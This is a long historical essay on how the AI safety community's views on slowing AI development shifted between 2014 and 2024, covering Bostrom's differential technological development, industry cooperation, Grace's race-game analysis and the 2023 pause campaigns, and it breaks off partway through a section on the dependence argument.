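# How the AI safety community's view of slowing AI changed, 2014–2024

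## 2014 to 2021: Bostrom's strategy and the habit of working with AI companies

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, funders, forum writers and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Its members have no single opinion. It formed in the 2000s and early 2010s around internet forums such as LessWrong and a few small institutes, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. For most of its history, its members argued for more research into making AI safe and said little in public about delaying it. That changed between 2022 and 2024, when many of them began to call for slower development and MIRI made a worldwide halt its main goal.

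Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research tries to make them do what people intend and to prevent catastrophe, and alignment research is the part of safety research that deals with a system's goals. Capabilities and safety research overlap, since a technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions also makes it a better product. But the worry about pace depends on distinguishing them, because capabilities researchers might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, before safety researchers know how to control it. So people in the community pay close attention to timelines, their estimates of how long AGI will take.

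Slowing AI means any deliberate reduction in the pace of capabilities research. It can range in scale from a scientist withholding a result to a government regulating the field. A pause is a temporary stop to training more powerful models, while a halt or moratorium has no fixed end. Whether slowing AI helps depends on what safety researchers would do with the extra years. If they can learn only from increasingly capable AI, slowing AI also slows their work. We call this the dependence argument.

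### Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded and directed the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Much of the book, which is about machines that greatly exceed human intelligence, deals with what he calls the control problem, or how the builders of such a machine could get it to do what they want. In chapter 14 he turns to whether anyone should try to change when the machine arrives and what arrives before it.

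He begins with an objection. Propose cutting the money for some research field because of where it might lead, and scientists will answer that the effort is pointless, since somebody will build whatever is feasible. Bostrom points out that people almost never reason this way when the money goes up. No laboratory asks the government to cut its grant on the ground that foreigners will do the work regardless. Self-serving bias may explain the double standard, he writes, but so may national interest: if an invention gives its inventors a small benefit and does a larger harm to the whole world, and the harm is coming anyway, a country may as well collect the benefit. (His joke version is a scientist who is sorry about the coming doomsday device and delighted to have won the grant for it.)

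Bostrom is willing to grant most of the factual premise. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Differential technological development*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mistakenly equates this conjecture with the scientists' objection. Bostrom accepts the conjecture for the sake of argument but still rejects the objection, because effort might cease and because, even if a technology is certain to come, funding decisions affect when it arrives, who invents it and what the world is like at that time. He therefore proposes the principle of differential technological development, which is to delay dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction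 or of permanent ruin), and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that lower it.

Only relative speed matters here. Bostrom imagines a device that accelerates everything by the same factor, and observes that it would change only when things happen. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *Differential technological development*, made a similar point about history. If the world of 1800 were replaced with the world of 1900, he argued, people would have a better century, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner.

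Bostrom had already proposed the principle in *Existential Risks* (2002). His reason then was that a ban probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and a single violation of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He thought people could still influence the rate and order of inventions. He listed superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early, because it would help against other dangers, particularly nanotechnology. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), suspects that few people today would classify it that way, and takes the reversal as a sign of how hard it is to say what the principle recommends in a given case.

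In 2014 Bostrom still held that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but nanotechnology could not protect them from superintelligence, so developing superintelligence first would mean facing one danger instead of two. But he now recognised that this reasoning depended on superintelligence being equally risky whenever it came. He gave "several quite strong reasons" to think the risk would fall over several decades. The main one was that people had only recently recognised the control problem, and most of the best ideas about it were about ten years old or less. He also hoped the world would become more peaceful and better coordinated, though he left readers to decide how much to hope for this.

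Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent exposed to it, so waiting adds danger. A step risk comes from a transition, and hurrying does little to reduce it, just as running across a minefield at double speed does not halve the danger. Building superintelligence might be a step risk, in which case preparation would help and haste would not. Because Bostrom judged the state risk at the time to be low, he thought a ten-year delay would add little danger and might allow a good deal of preparation.

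Bostrom did not think that more time would by itself help with the control problem. He thought time might be decisive for problems that people solve through experience, such as learning to avoid war. But the control problem required foresight, reasoning and theoretical insight, and nobody could get direct experience of an "intelligence explosion" (the rapid self-improvement he expected on the way to superintelligence) until it was too late to use it. Preparation therefore depended on how much intellectual progress people had made by then and how well they could apply it. He expected trial and error to play only a limited part in that progress, although experiment would probably play a large part in building AI.

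This is close to the reverse of the dependence argument. Bostrom thought people could work out how to control a superintelligence without AI advancing further, so delay would give safety research a chance to catch up. Delay would be worth less if safety research turned out to need experiments on more advanced systems. That worry fits his concept of "technology coupling", in which developing one technology tends to lead to another, as a necessary precursor or an obvious next step. He warned that there is no use in hurrying towards a good technology if the only way to get it is to develop a very bad one first. His example was the emulation of human brains on computers, where the research might first produce a crude brain-inspired AI. In the final chapter he came closer to safety research itself, warning that some work on the control problem would also help people build more competent AI, and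 that work which brings superintelligence sooner could easily do net harm.

### The case against faster computers

Bostrom applied the principle at length to computer hardware and tentatively concluded that people who count future generations equally with their own should not welcome faster chips. One of his four concerns was that faster computers would bring machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to solve the control problem. Another was that computing power can substitute for skill. With enough of it, a programmer can use brute-force methods, such as generating huge numbers of candidate programs and keeping the best, to build a working system without much understanding of why it works. Bostrom thought such systems might be harder to control than carefully engineered ones.

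His next concern is what he calls hardware overhang. When chips improve quickly, the world's computers may be far more powerful than necessary to run the right program by the time somebody finds it. The program could then use the spare computing power to go abruptly from modest to superhuman ability, leaving people little chance to react. The last effect is that cheap computing helps small projects compete with large ones, which Bostrom considers dangerous if large projects are the more careful ones. Ten years later, Nielsen describes a similar pattern in which the best AI systems take enormous teams and budgets to build, but a few years later a tiny team with limited resources can often outdo them.

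Some people objected at the time. Katja Grace, who would publish an open case for slowing AI in 2022, ran an online reading group on the book, and her post *Superintelligence 27* (March 2015) includes a summary of disagreements by Kenzi Amodei. One concerns Bostrom's remark that existing hardware is already good enough for most applications that help people communicate and deliberate. People in the 1800s probably felt they had enough machines too, and they would have been wrong. The other is that no alien civilisation has visibly colonised space, so something may usually stop civilisations first. That something is probably not a runaway AI, which would itself spread visibly through space. If something else usually stops civilisations, waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom supposed. This argument relies on one observation and a contested way of reasoning from it, so it is hard to give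 it much weight, but it does challenge the premise that delay does little harm.

Bostrom himself raises the more serious counterargument. His reasoning so far has been impersonal, counting possible future people the same as present ones. But almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century by default, and a well-controlled superintelligence could very probably keep them alive and healthy indefinitely. Someone who cares mainly about existing people therefore has a reason to want it soon, even at some added risk. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) repeats the point and lists "speedy AI progress" alongside AI safety among the aims of good policy. In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace replies that the argument weakens as medicine improves, because once people have a fair chance of very long lives by some other route, they have a great deal to lose and should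 be cautious again. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing.

Bostrom largely set this analysis aside. He wrote that it seemed difficult to have much influence over the pace of hardware progress, so people should concentrate on other things, though he allowed that somebody might later find a way. There was at least one way to influence it, and Nielsen points to ASML, a company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2018, the United States pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China.

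### Why the principle did not become a campaign

Hardly any readers of Bostrom's book went on to demand slower AI, though they could have. Most took up only the milder half of its principle, which was to avoid speeding up capabilities research and to work on safety themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, and Anna Salamon had already recommended in 2012 that progress on safety should "outpace" progress on capability. That wording leaves open whether to speed up safety research or slow down capabilities research, and people chose to speed up safety research.

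Bostrom gave the AI safety community no reason to avoid working with AI companies. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks for more strategic analysis, a base of thoughtful donors and recruits, technical safety work, and better practices among AI researchers, who might start by stating a commitment to safety. He compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and the chance that they will all put it down seems to him "almost negligible".

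The AI safety community doubted governments throughout this period. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and among the most senior AI researchers to take the danger seriously, wrote in 2014, "No one in the field is calling for regulation of basic research". He thought such regulation was infeasible and, given AI's potential benefits, misdirected. He wanted the field to change its own goals instead. Bostrom and colleagues worried that legislators would rush through ill-conceived regulation. Nielsen thinks the community dismissed bans too easily. People fit locks on their houses even though locks won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never got it banned outright, but they plausibly made some kinds of reactor so expensive that nobody developed them, which suggests that the public partly decides whether a technology has "large commercial potential". This seems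 right, but it doesn't address the case Bostrom cared most about, in which a single breach of a ban would be enough to cause disaster.

Another reason not to call for a slowdown was to stay on good terms with the people who build AI. Many of them found worries about AI risk silly. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The safety community wanted such people to listen, so it had little wish to begin by asking them to stop. In a 2020 explainer, the research group Convergence Analysis tentatively made a more general argument that people like technology, funding and access to knowledge, so anyone who tries to restrict them will meet far more resistance than someone who promotes a useful safeguard. The group added, also tentatively, that restrictions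 on research have a patchy record.

Good relations with AI developers also promised influence. In his last chapter, Bostrom hopes for AI projects that would give up a promising design if they learned that a different approach was slightly safer, though he admits that such projects are not easy to build. Someone would have to tell them about the safer approach and be believed. If the people who would one day build AGI were willing to listen, a public campaign against their work might make them stop listening.

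The fear of losing a race supported the same conclusion. In chapter 14, Bostrom includes a small model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions, and the best performer wins. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and at equilibrium (where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone) they all take none. The pressure to skip precautions is weaker when the teams differ more in capability, because a little extra risk is then less likely to change who wins, and stronger when there are more teams. One can draw two conflicting lessons from this, since a careful developer who drops out leaves the field to careless ones, while one who joins adds a competitor. Collaboration among the teams looks like the way out, and Bostrom favoured it, but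 he added a caveat that later became relevant, which was that collaboration may be bad for safety to the extent that it speeds up the work.

### From Puerto Rico to Anthropic

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies and people worried about AI. An open letter came out around the same time. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including Russell, Stephen Hawking and the founders of the London laboratory DeepMind. They asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, but not for AI development to be reduced or delayed. Elon Musk then gave the institute 10 million dollars for research grants. Morale improved considerably, and in March a commenter on *Superintelligence 27* wrote that awareness of AI risk had made "a huge leap since the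 beginning of this year".

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and some people in the community hoped that a single laboratory with a comfortable lead would take its time. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, partly to give Google a competitor. In Bostrom's model, this added a team. The founders said that a leading laboratory should put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

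The community largely accepted this strategy. The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where attendees agreed on 23 principles. These included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but not a slower pace of development. A few months later Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of safety research, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and less from what the money would buy.

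OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, set out the reasoning for cooperation about as explicitly as it was ever stated. OpenAI feared a late race to AGI with no time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and its concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also wrote that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have any effect on how AI turns out, which meant it could not slow down much on its own.

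OpenAI's vice president of research, Dario Amodei, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In 2021 they launched Anthropic, a company with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a longstanding donor to MIRI, led its first large funding round, of $124 million. People have continued to move between safety organisations and AI companies since then. For example, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025, after more than six years, to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models.

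Critics inside the community later saw these years as a disaster. They thought OpenAI had ruined whatever chance there had been for a single developer to lead the field without having to rush, and that the future founders of Anthropic had done much of the damage while they still worked there. Those founders helped scale up the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also published "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power, and which competitors could use to decide what to buy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and Microsoft began competing in earnest. By early 2023 the forecast for superintelligence on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from 2043 to 2031, though even a critic who cited the figure thought forecasters had overreacted. It is impossible to measure how much of the change OpenAI caused, but some defenders estimate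 a year at most.

The companies answered that others would build powerful AI if they didn't, and that the world was better off with people worried about its risks leading development. Anthropic could also point to some restraint, since it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't release it until 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic added that safety research needs strong models, a claim that became a separate dispute in 2023.

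OpenAI gave a more ambitious reply in February 2023, when Altman wrote that AGI might be safest if it arrived early and gradually, because less unused computing power would have accumulated by then. Bostrom had used this idea of an overhang as a reason to regret faster chips, but Altman took the chips as given and concluded that it was better to build the software early, before chips got much more powerful. Altman's argument works only if building early does not itself lead to more chips. Critics replied that it clearly had, since Nvidia and its suppliers invested more in both new designs and production capacity after ChatGPT.

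## 2022: the case for slowing AI is made openly

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to write about the alignment problem, announced on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve it. He published the post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", for April Fools' Day, but his despair was real. He wrote that since survival looked unattainable, people should try to improve the odds slightly and so die with more dignity. He didn't think winning over the AI companies would help much, because even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

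Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons in June, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He argued that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth. He mentioned such a halt to show how bad the situation was, but two years later MIRI was asking for something close to it.

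Some readers wondered why, if alignment was hopeless, MIRI didn't recommend trying something else. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, an April LessWrong post, imagines a researcher who is over 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail, but still advises everyone to work on it and ignore the alternatives. The author doesn't quite accuse Yudkowsky of this, but sees no obvious difference. Other options included persuading much of the field to switch to safety research, or getting countries to agree to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one.

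People who doubted policy work usually pointed to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more contagious or deadly in order to study them. Governments hadn't banned it even after Covid, so the doubters told the optimists to win that easier fight first. *The case for Doing Something Else* objects that one could equally forbid alignment researchers to work on the hard problem until they had solved the easy versions. A commenter defended the comparison, since MIRI itself had worked on simplified problems as a way into the real one. The author replied that nobody else had waited for MIRI to finish those before starting work, and that a gain-of-function ban that took eight years to win might come too late to be useful practice. The author also asked how much effort the community had ever put into such a ban. It had put in very little, so the failure is better evidence about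 governments than about what a serious campaign could do.

### lc and the "quasi-taboo"

Earlier in April, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc had published "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like". It starts with Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences but doesn't rely on them alone, so it also sabotages Iranian facilities, gets its allies to impose sanctions and tries to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. The argument that Iran will get the bomb eventually wouldn't sway Israeli planners much, because they value each day Iran doesn't have one. Many people on LessWrong thought AGI would be far worse than an Iranian bomb and had almost no hope for existing safety research. Yet they weren't trying to talk DeepMind's researchers out of their work, and lc was surprised to learn that the idea was "quasi-taboo".

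lc wanted nonviolent persuasion and had tried some on EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that trained large language models and released them openly. Many of its members already accepted the arguments about AI risk. lc joined the group's online chat and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. By the end, some had admitted that publishing a particular technical post was a mistake, and that they were perhaps too fond of publishing impressive work. Soon afterwards the group started using its models for alignment research, as it had hinted it would. lc didn't know whether the conversation had any lasting effect, and it is thin evidence for the strategy anyway, because these people agreed about the danger before lc arrived. As one commenter pointed out, most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not.

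Other commenters worried that the researchers who quit would be the ones who cared most about alignment. lc replied that these researchers' concern did little good while they were bringing AGI closer. Some thought the companies would replace anyone who left, but lc believed very few people were good enough to do the work. lc conceded that delaying tactics would probably fail once it was common knowledge how to build AGI for one to ten billion dollars.

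Commenters also argued about the word "taboo". One had discussed slowing AI with various people for five years and said those people took the idea seriously but mostly disagreed with it, which is not the same as a taboo. Another felt a wordless inhibition about the subject, like the embarrassment of explaining to a shop clerk early in the pandemic why they were buying so many cans. lc withdrew the word but still reported "weird resistance". Another commenter noticed that most readers seemed to agree with the post, and asked whether the consensus against slowing AI had ever been real or whether people had only been signalling it to each other. This seems a good question, because people can keep a view to themselves for years when they think everyone around them holds the opposite one.

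The most informative comment came from someone who had argued against slowing AI for years. They had reasoned that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though nearly all climate scientists agree about the harm. AGI was in a worse position, as if climatology didn't exist and the only recognised experts on fossil fuels were oil engineers and executives. They had therefore wanted to convince the industry first, which meant not antagonising it or calling for bans yet. They changed their mind for two reasons. Their median estimate for AGI had fallen from about 2040 to about 2030, so time was running out. They had also come to doubt their assumption that a slowdown would get easier as AGI approached because frightening demonstrations and accidents would alert people to the danger.

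Both reasons are about timing. Winning over an industry takes years, and delaying a call for bans makes sense only if the call will be better received later. Neither reason involves whether safety research depends on progress in AI, and the commenter hadn't changed their mind about that.

### Alexander's objections

In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (August 2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists are friends. They go to the same parties, and an activist might get bored of protesting and go into the coal business. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. He allowed that building AI and aligning it might go together, as building aeroplanes goes with stopping them from crashing. But many people in AI safety thought the best hope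 was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it, and working on more powerful AI seemed to do the opposite. Perhaps, he suggested, they should be less friendly to AI developers. They could show mild disapproval when a friend took a capabilities job, or press for regulation, if only because burdensome rules might hobble the industry as they had nuclear power in America.

Alexander then gave reasons to dislike the idea, which Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, boils down to three:

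- Safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, and so hand the race to someone more reckless.
- Avoiding a race would require coordination with the whole world, including large and frightening countries that are hard to talk to.
- Campaigning for slower AI would betray the community's friends in the companies, whose goodwill helps to get safety taken seriously there.

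One of Alexander's readers thought the right strategy depended on timelines. If AGI is a century away, friendships with today's companies hardly matter, because other people will build it, and there is time for laws and attitudes to change. If it is only a decade or two away, the best hope is to influence the people building it as much as possible. lc's commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortening timelines, so the choice of strategy must also have depended on how much people thought that influence was worth.

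*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, the research group that Grace ran, calls for an AI equivalent of the environmentalists who promote alternative energy. These people would want space travel and long lives but wouldn't accept that AGI was inevitable, and they would consider whether it was better to pursue each goal directly.

### Grace's case for slowing AI

Grace published her own post on 22 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though she had been arguing with people about the subject for months. She tentatively favours trying to slow AI, could be talked out of it, and mainly wants people to think before they rule it out. She objects to a double standard among the people around her, who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When this proved too hard, they dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous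 AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

She uses "slowing" to mean any of three things. AI progress in general could slow, for instance because funding fell. People and money could move from riskier work, such as very large models, to something else. Or researchers could halt a whole category of work until they were confident it was safe, which for some systems might mean forever. The community had already discussed some of this under other names, including Bostrom's differential technological development, but she thought it had neglected simply trying to slow AI now.

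Many people thought slowing AI would be a radical and unheard-of way to treat a technology. Grace answers with a list of technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing half a million people a year worldwide. Useful inventions can also go undeveloped for a surprisingly long time without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

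Some of these examples support her argument better than others. Genetic modification of humans may be the best, because countries that might have gained an edge from it have mostly avoided it without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried it. Nuclear technology is a worse precedent because, as a LessWrong commenter observed, governments held back the peaceful use and kept the weapons. If they treated AI the same way, people would lose many of its benefits and still face military systems that plan against an enemy.

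Grace also thinks people picture coordination too grandly, as a treaty that every country is tempted to break. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because eating sand is a bad idea. If AGI would probably kill the people who build it along with everyone else, accurate information could do much to deter them, and social stigma and similar laws in different places could also help. Another commenter objected that developers choose whether to build something 1% better than the current best model, which usually goes well, rather than choosing between AGI and nothing. Some later step may kill everyone, but nobody knows which one, and if 99 laboratories stop in time, the hundredth can still take it.

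### The race game

Grace responds most carefully to Alexander's fear of losing an arms race. She begins with two players who each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is always the better choice in this ordinary arms race, because a player ends up with 9 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if the other does. So both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

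She then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone loses 10, on top of the amount deducted for building. In this "suicide race" nobody has a reason to build, whatever the other player does. Few people are that pessimistic, so in her last version there is a 50% chance of disaster if anyone builds, and the expected payoffs are halfway between those of the other two games.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | No danger | Certain disaster | 50% chance of disaster |
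|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |
| Only player 1 builds | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |

Now each player does best by copying the other. If the other player builds, a player gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. If the other holds back, a player gets −1 by building and 0 by holding back.

Let *p* be the chance that building causes disaster. If the other player holds back, building has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p* and holding back gives 0, so building is better only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building gives −1 − 10*p* and holding back gives −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. With these payoffs, each player should build if *p* is below 45%, hold back if it is above 90%, and do whatever the other does in between.

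In that middle range, a player's best choice depends largely on how much they trust the other not to build. At a 50% chance of disaster, building is better if they think the other is more than 20% likely to build. At 60%, building is better only if they think the other is more than 50% likely to build.

Grace says that the numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If disaster means a loss of 100 units and losing the race still means a loss of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because a player whose rival is building anyway faces the same risk of disaster either way and may as well avoid losing the race too. She cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. At that risk, her original payoffs produce an ordinary arms race, while the harsher ones put the game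 around the point where mutual restraint becomes stable. The game therefore refutes the idea that racing is always rational, but it gives little reason for restraint to someone who is sure that the other side will build.

In a more elaborate model that Grace built in a spreadsheet, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome for a time, and the rival puts everything into capabilities. The best response is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because this gets the rival halfway to full safety. The result depends on the rival using the safety research, and a friend of Grace's doubted that it would. Grace claims only that small changes in plausible assumptions can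 reverse the answer, not that the models are good.

### Friends in the companies

The worry about betrayal came from the strategy of cooperation that the community had followed since 2015. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected a push for regulation to fail because everybody likes jobs and cures for diseases. He thought the push would also make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

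She rejects the word "defecting", the game theorist's term for betraying a partner. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think AI might do it, so she argues that asking for caution is cooperating with them. She adds that they have no right to endanger everyone else. She calls it an odd kind of cooperation when safety people keep quiet about what they want while the other side builds the dangerous thing. If people fear that companies will retaliate, she thinks they should call it fear of punishment. She also notes that most people don't belong to the AI safety community and have no such friendships to lose, so some of them could do the campaigning.

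This deals with the moral charge better than the practical one, since a company that feels attacked may stop listening whether or not it has been wronged. A sceptical commenter on LessWrong thought Grace was also overestimating her support. The commenter argued that most AI companies spent almost nothing on preventing catastrophe and so were unlikely to give up large profits for it, while policymakers found the danger too speculative. It would be easier to get them to allow safety testing, or to fund research that might produce convincing evidence. Others replied that the public was already uneasy, and that weak public feeling had been enough to slow genetically modified crops. One pointed out that the US government had just cut China off from advanced AI chips, so it was able to interfere with AI.

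Grace thinks persuasion is easier than her friends suppose. She had discussed AI risk with Uber drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist without much trouble, and when she wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred replied. But people willing to discuss a danger may still be unwilling to make sacrifices to avoid it, as the sceptic's comparison with climate change suggests. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, but says she has little evidence for this.

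Grace thinks even the year or two that Yudkowsky had dismissed would be worth a great deal. In that time, safety research would continue, governments would change, and public opinion might move as fast as it did in February 2020, which could buy more time. In response to Bostrom's point that people now alive have a reason to want superintelligence soon, she says narrower AI might do a lot for medicine without AGI. She also lists arguments that safety research is best done late or needs experience with capabilities, but thinks they could go either way. These arguments became the main dispute of 2023.

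### What reviewers made of it later

LessWrong's users hold an annual vote on older posts and write short reviews for it. One reviewer recalled that Grace's post went against the prevailing narrative and helped change it. Another called it "quite influential", but described their own review as trivial and written only so that the post could go to a vote. The reviewer who went into the most detail said their best guess was that the post was "very" influential. They said that they and many others changed strategy around the time it appeared, and that slowing AI became a much more common goal. It is hard to know how much the post contributed to this change, because ChatGPT had just shown millions of people what AI could do.

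The same reviewer had read an early draft and hesitated over its central strategy, and later felt that this hesitation had been partly right. They thought most of the arguments were good, but the campaigning they had since seen around those arguments seemed much more rhetorical and often violated principles they cared about. They believed that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, so stopping a technology should require a very strong reason.

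## 2023: public campaigns and the dispute over whether safety research needs stronger AI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the important developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree to the pause quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, while other work on AI could continue. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory paused.

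Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, he called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lower the limit as algorithms improved, and track every advanced chip sold. He also said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

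In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no specific policy proposal, which is probably why the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it.

The first protests were small. In May, PauseAI, newly founded by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, demonstrated outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The group wanted an international agreement to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers could show that such models were safe. In September, Holly Elmore led a protest at Meta's office in San Francisco against the company's practice of publishing its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.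 In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalls almost more interest from reporters than she could handle. Far fewer reporters covered her next protest, about an upcoming AI summit in Britain. She wondered if they had found the conflict harder to see because nobody in the building behind her was doing what she wanted stopped.

Once people were asking for a pause, they had to explain what safety researchers would do during it. Many of these researchers now thought they would get little done without stronger models.

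### Why safety researchers might need stronger models

Bostrom had expected work on the control problem to rely mainly on foresight and theory. Language models also let researchers experiment on existing systems. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, pointed out that GPT-3 had enough medical knowledge to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Getting GPT-3 to give its best advice would be practice for supervising an AI that has more knowledge than its supervisors.

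Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested an exercise called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. They then look for ways to help the less able group train the model to the experts' standard without the experts' help. Until about 2019 researchers had hardly any models good enough for this work, and Cotra expected many more opportunities as companies trained more and larger models.

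Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published two weeks before the open letter in 2023, went further and gave the need to do safety research on the most advanced models as a major reason for the company's existence. It argued that some of the worst problems might arise only in AI close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only with large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Researchers would also have to find out whether a method still worked as models grew, and if large models were dangerous, they would need large models to prove it. Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety might bring dangerous technology sooner.

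Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, repeated the argument in a statement to the US Senate. Andy Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's essay, found the argument unpersuasive because the essay barely discussed incentives. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would have strong reasons to go faster, and he wanted to know why they wouldn't. These incentives are a good reason to distrust a company that uses the argument to justify its own products, but the argument could still be correct.

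In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) used the dependence argument to oppose a pause. Belrose worked at EleutherAI, the collective that lc had tried to talk out of capabilities research. She thought alignment depended on feedback, in which researchers watch what an AI does, correct it and repeat. She argued that a pause would leave researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well.

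Belrose also thought the field's history showed that safety research needs stronger AI. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems. By MIRI's own account its research had failed, and Belrose considered Russell's main research programme mostly irrelevant to modern AI. But the field gained people and money in the same years as it gained better models, so it is hard to say which made the difference. A 2023 pause would also have differed from the earlier period because researchers would have had GPT-4, the kind of model the earlier theorists lacked.

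Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, also worried that the campaigners would make AI safety resemble the parts of environmentalism that block nuclear power. Nobody would say they wanted to slow alignment research, but the rules they won might have a similar effect by making it hard for researchers to get access to advanced models. He partly attributed the new enthusiasm for a pause to people deciding that alignment was hopeless. Someone replied that these people had instead come to expect AGI sooner, which left less chance of finishing the research in time. If so, they could favour a pause without having changed their minds about how safety research works.

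### Two versions of the dependence argument

"Safety research depends on AI progress" can mean two things, with different consequences for a pause. The numbers in this illustration are invented.
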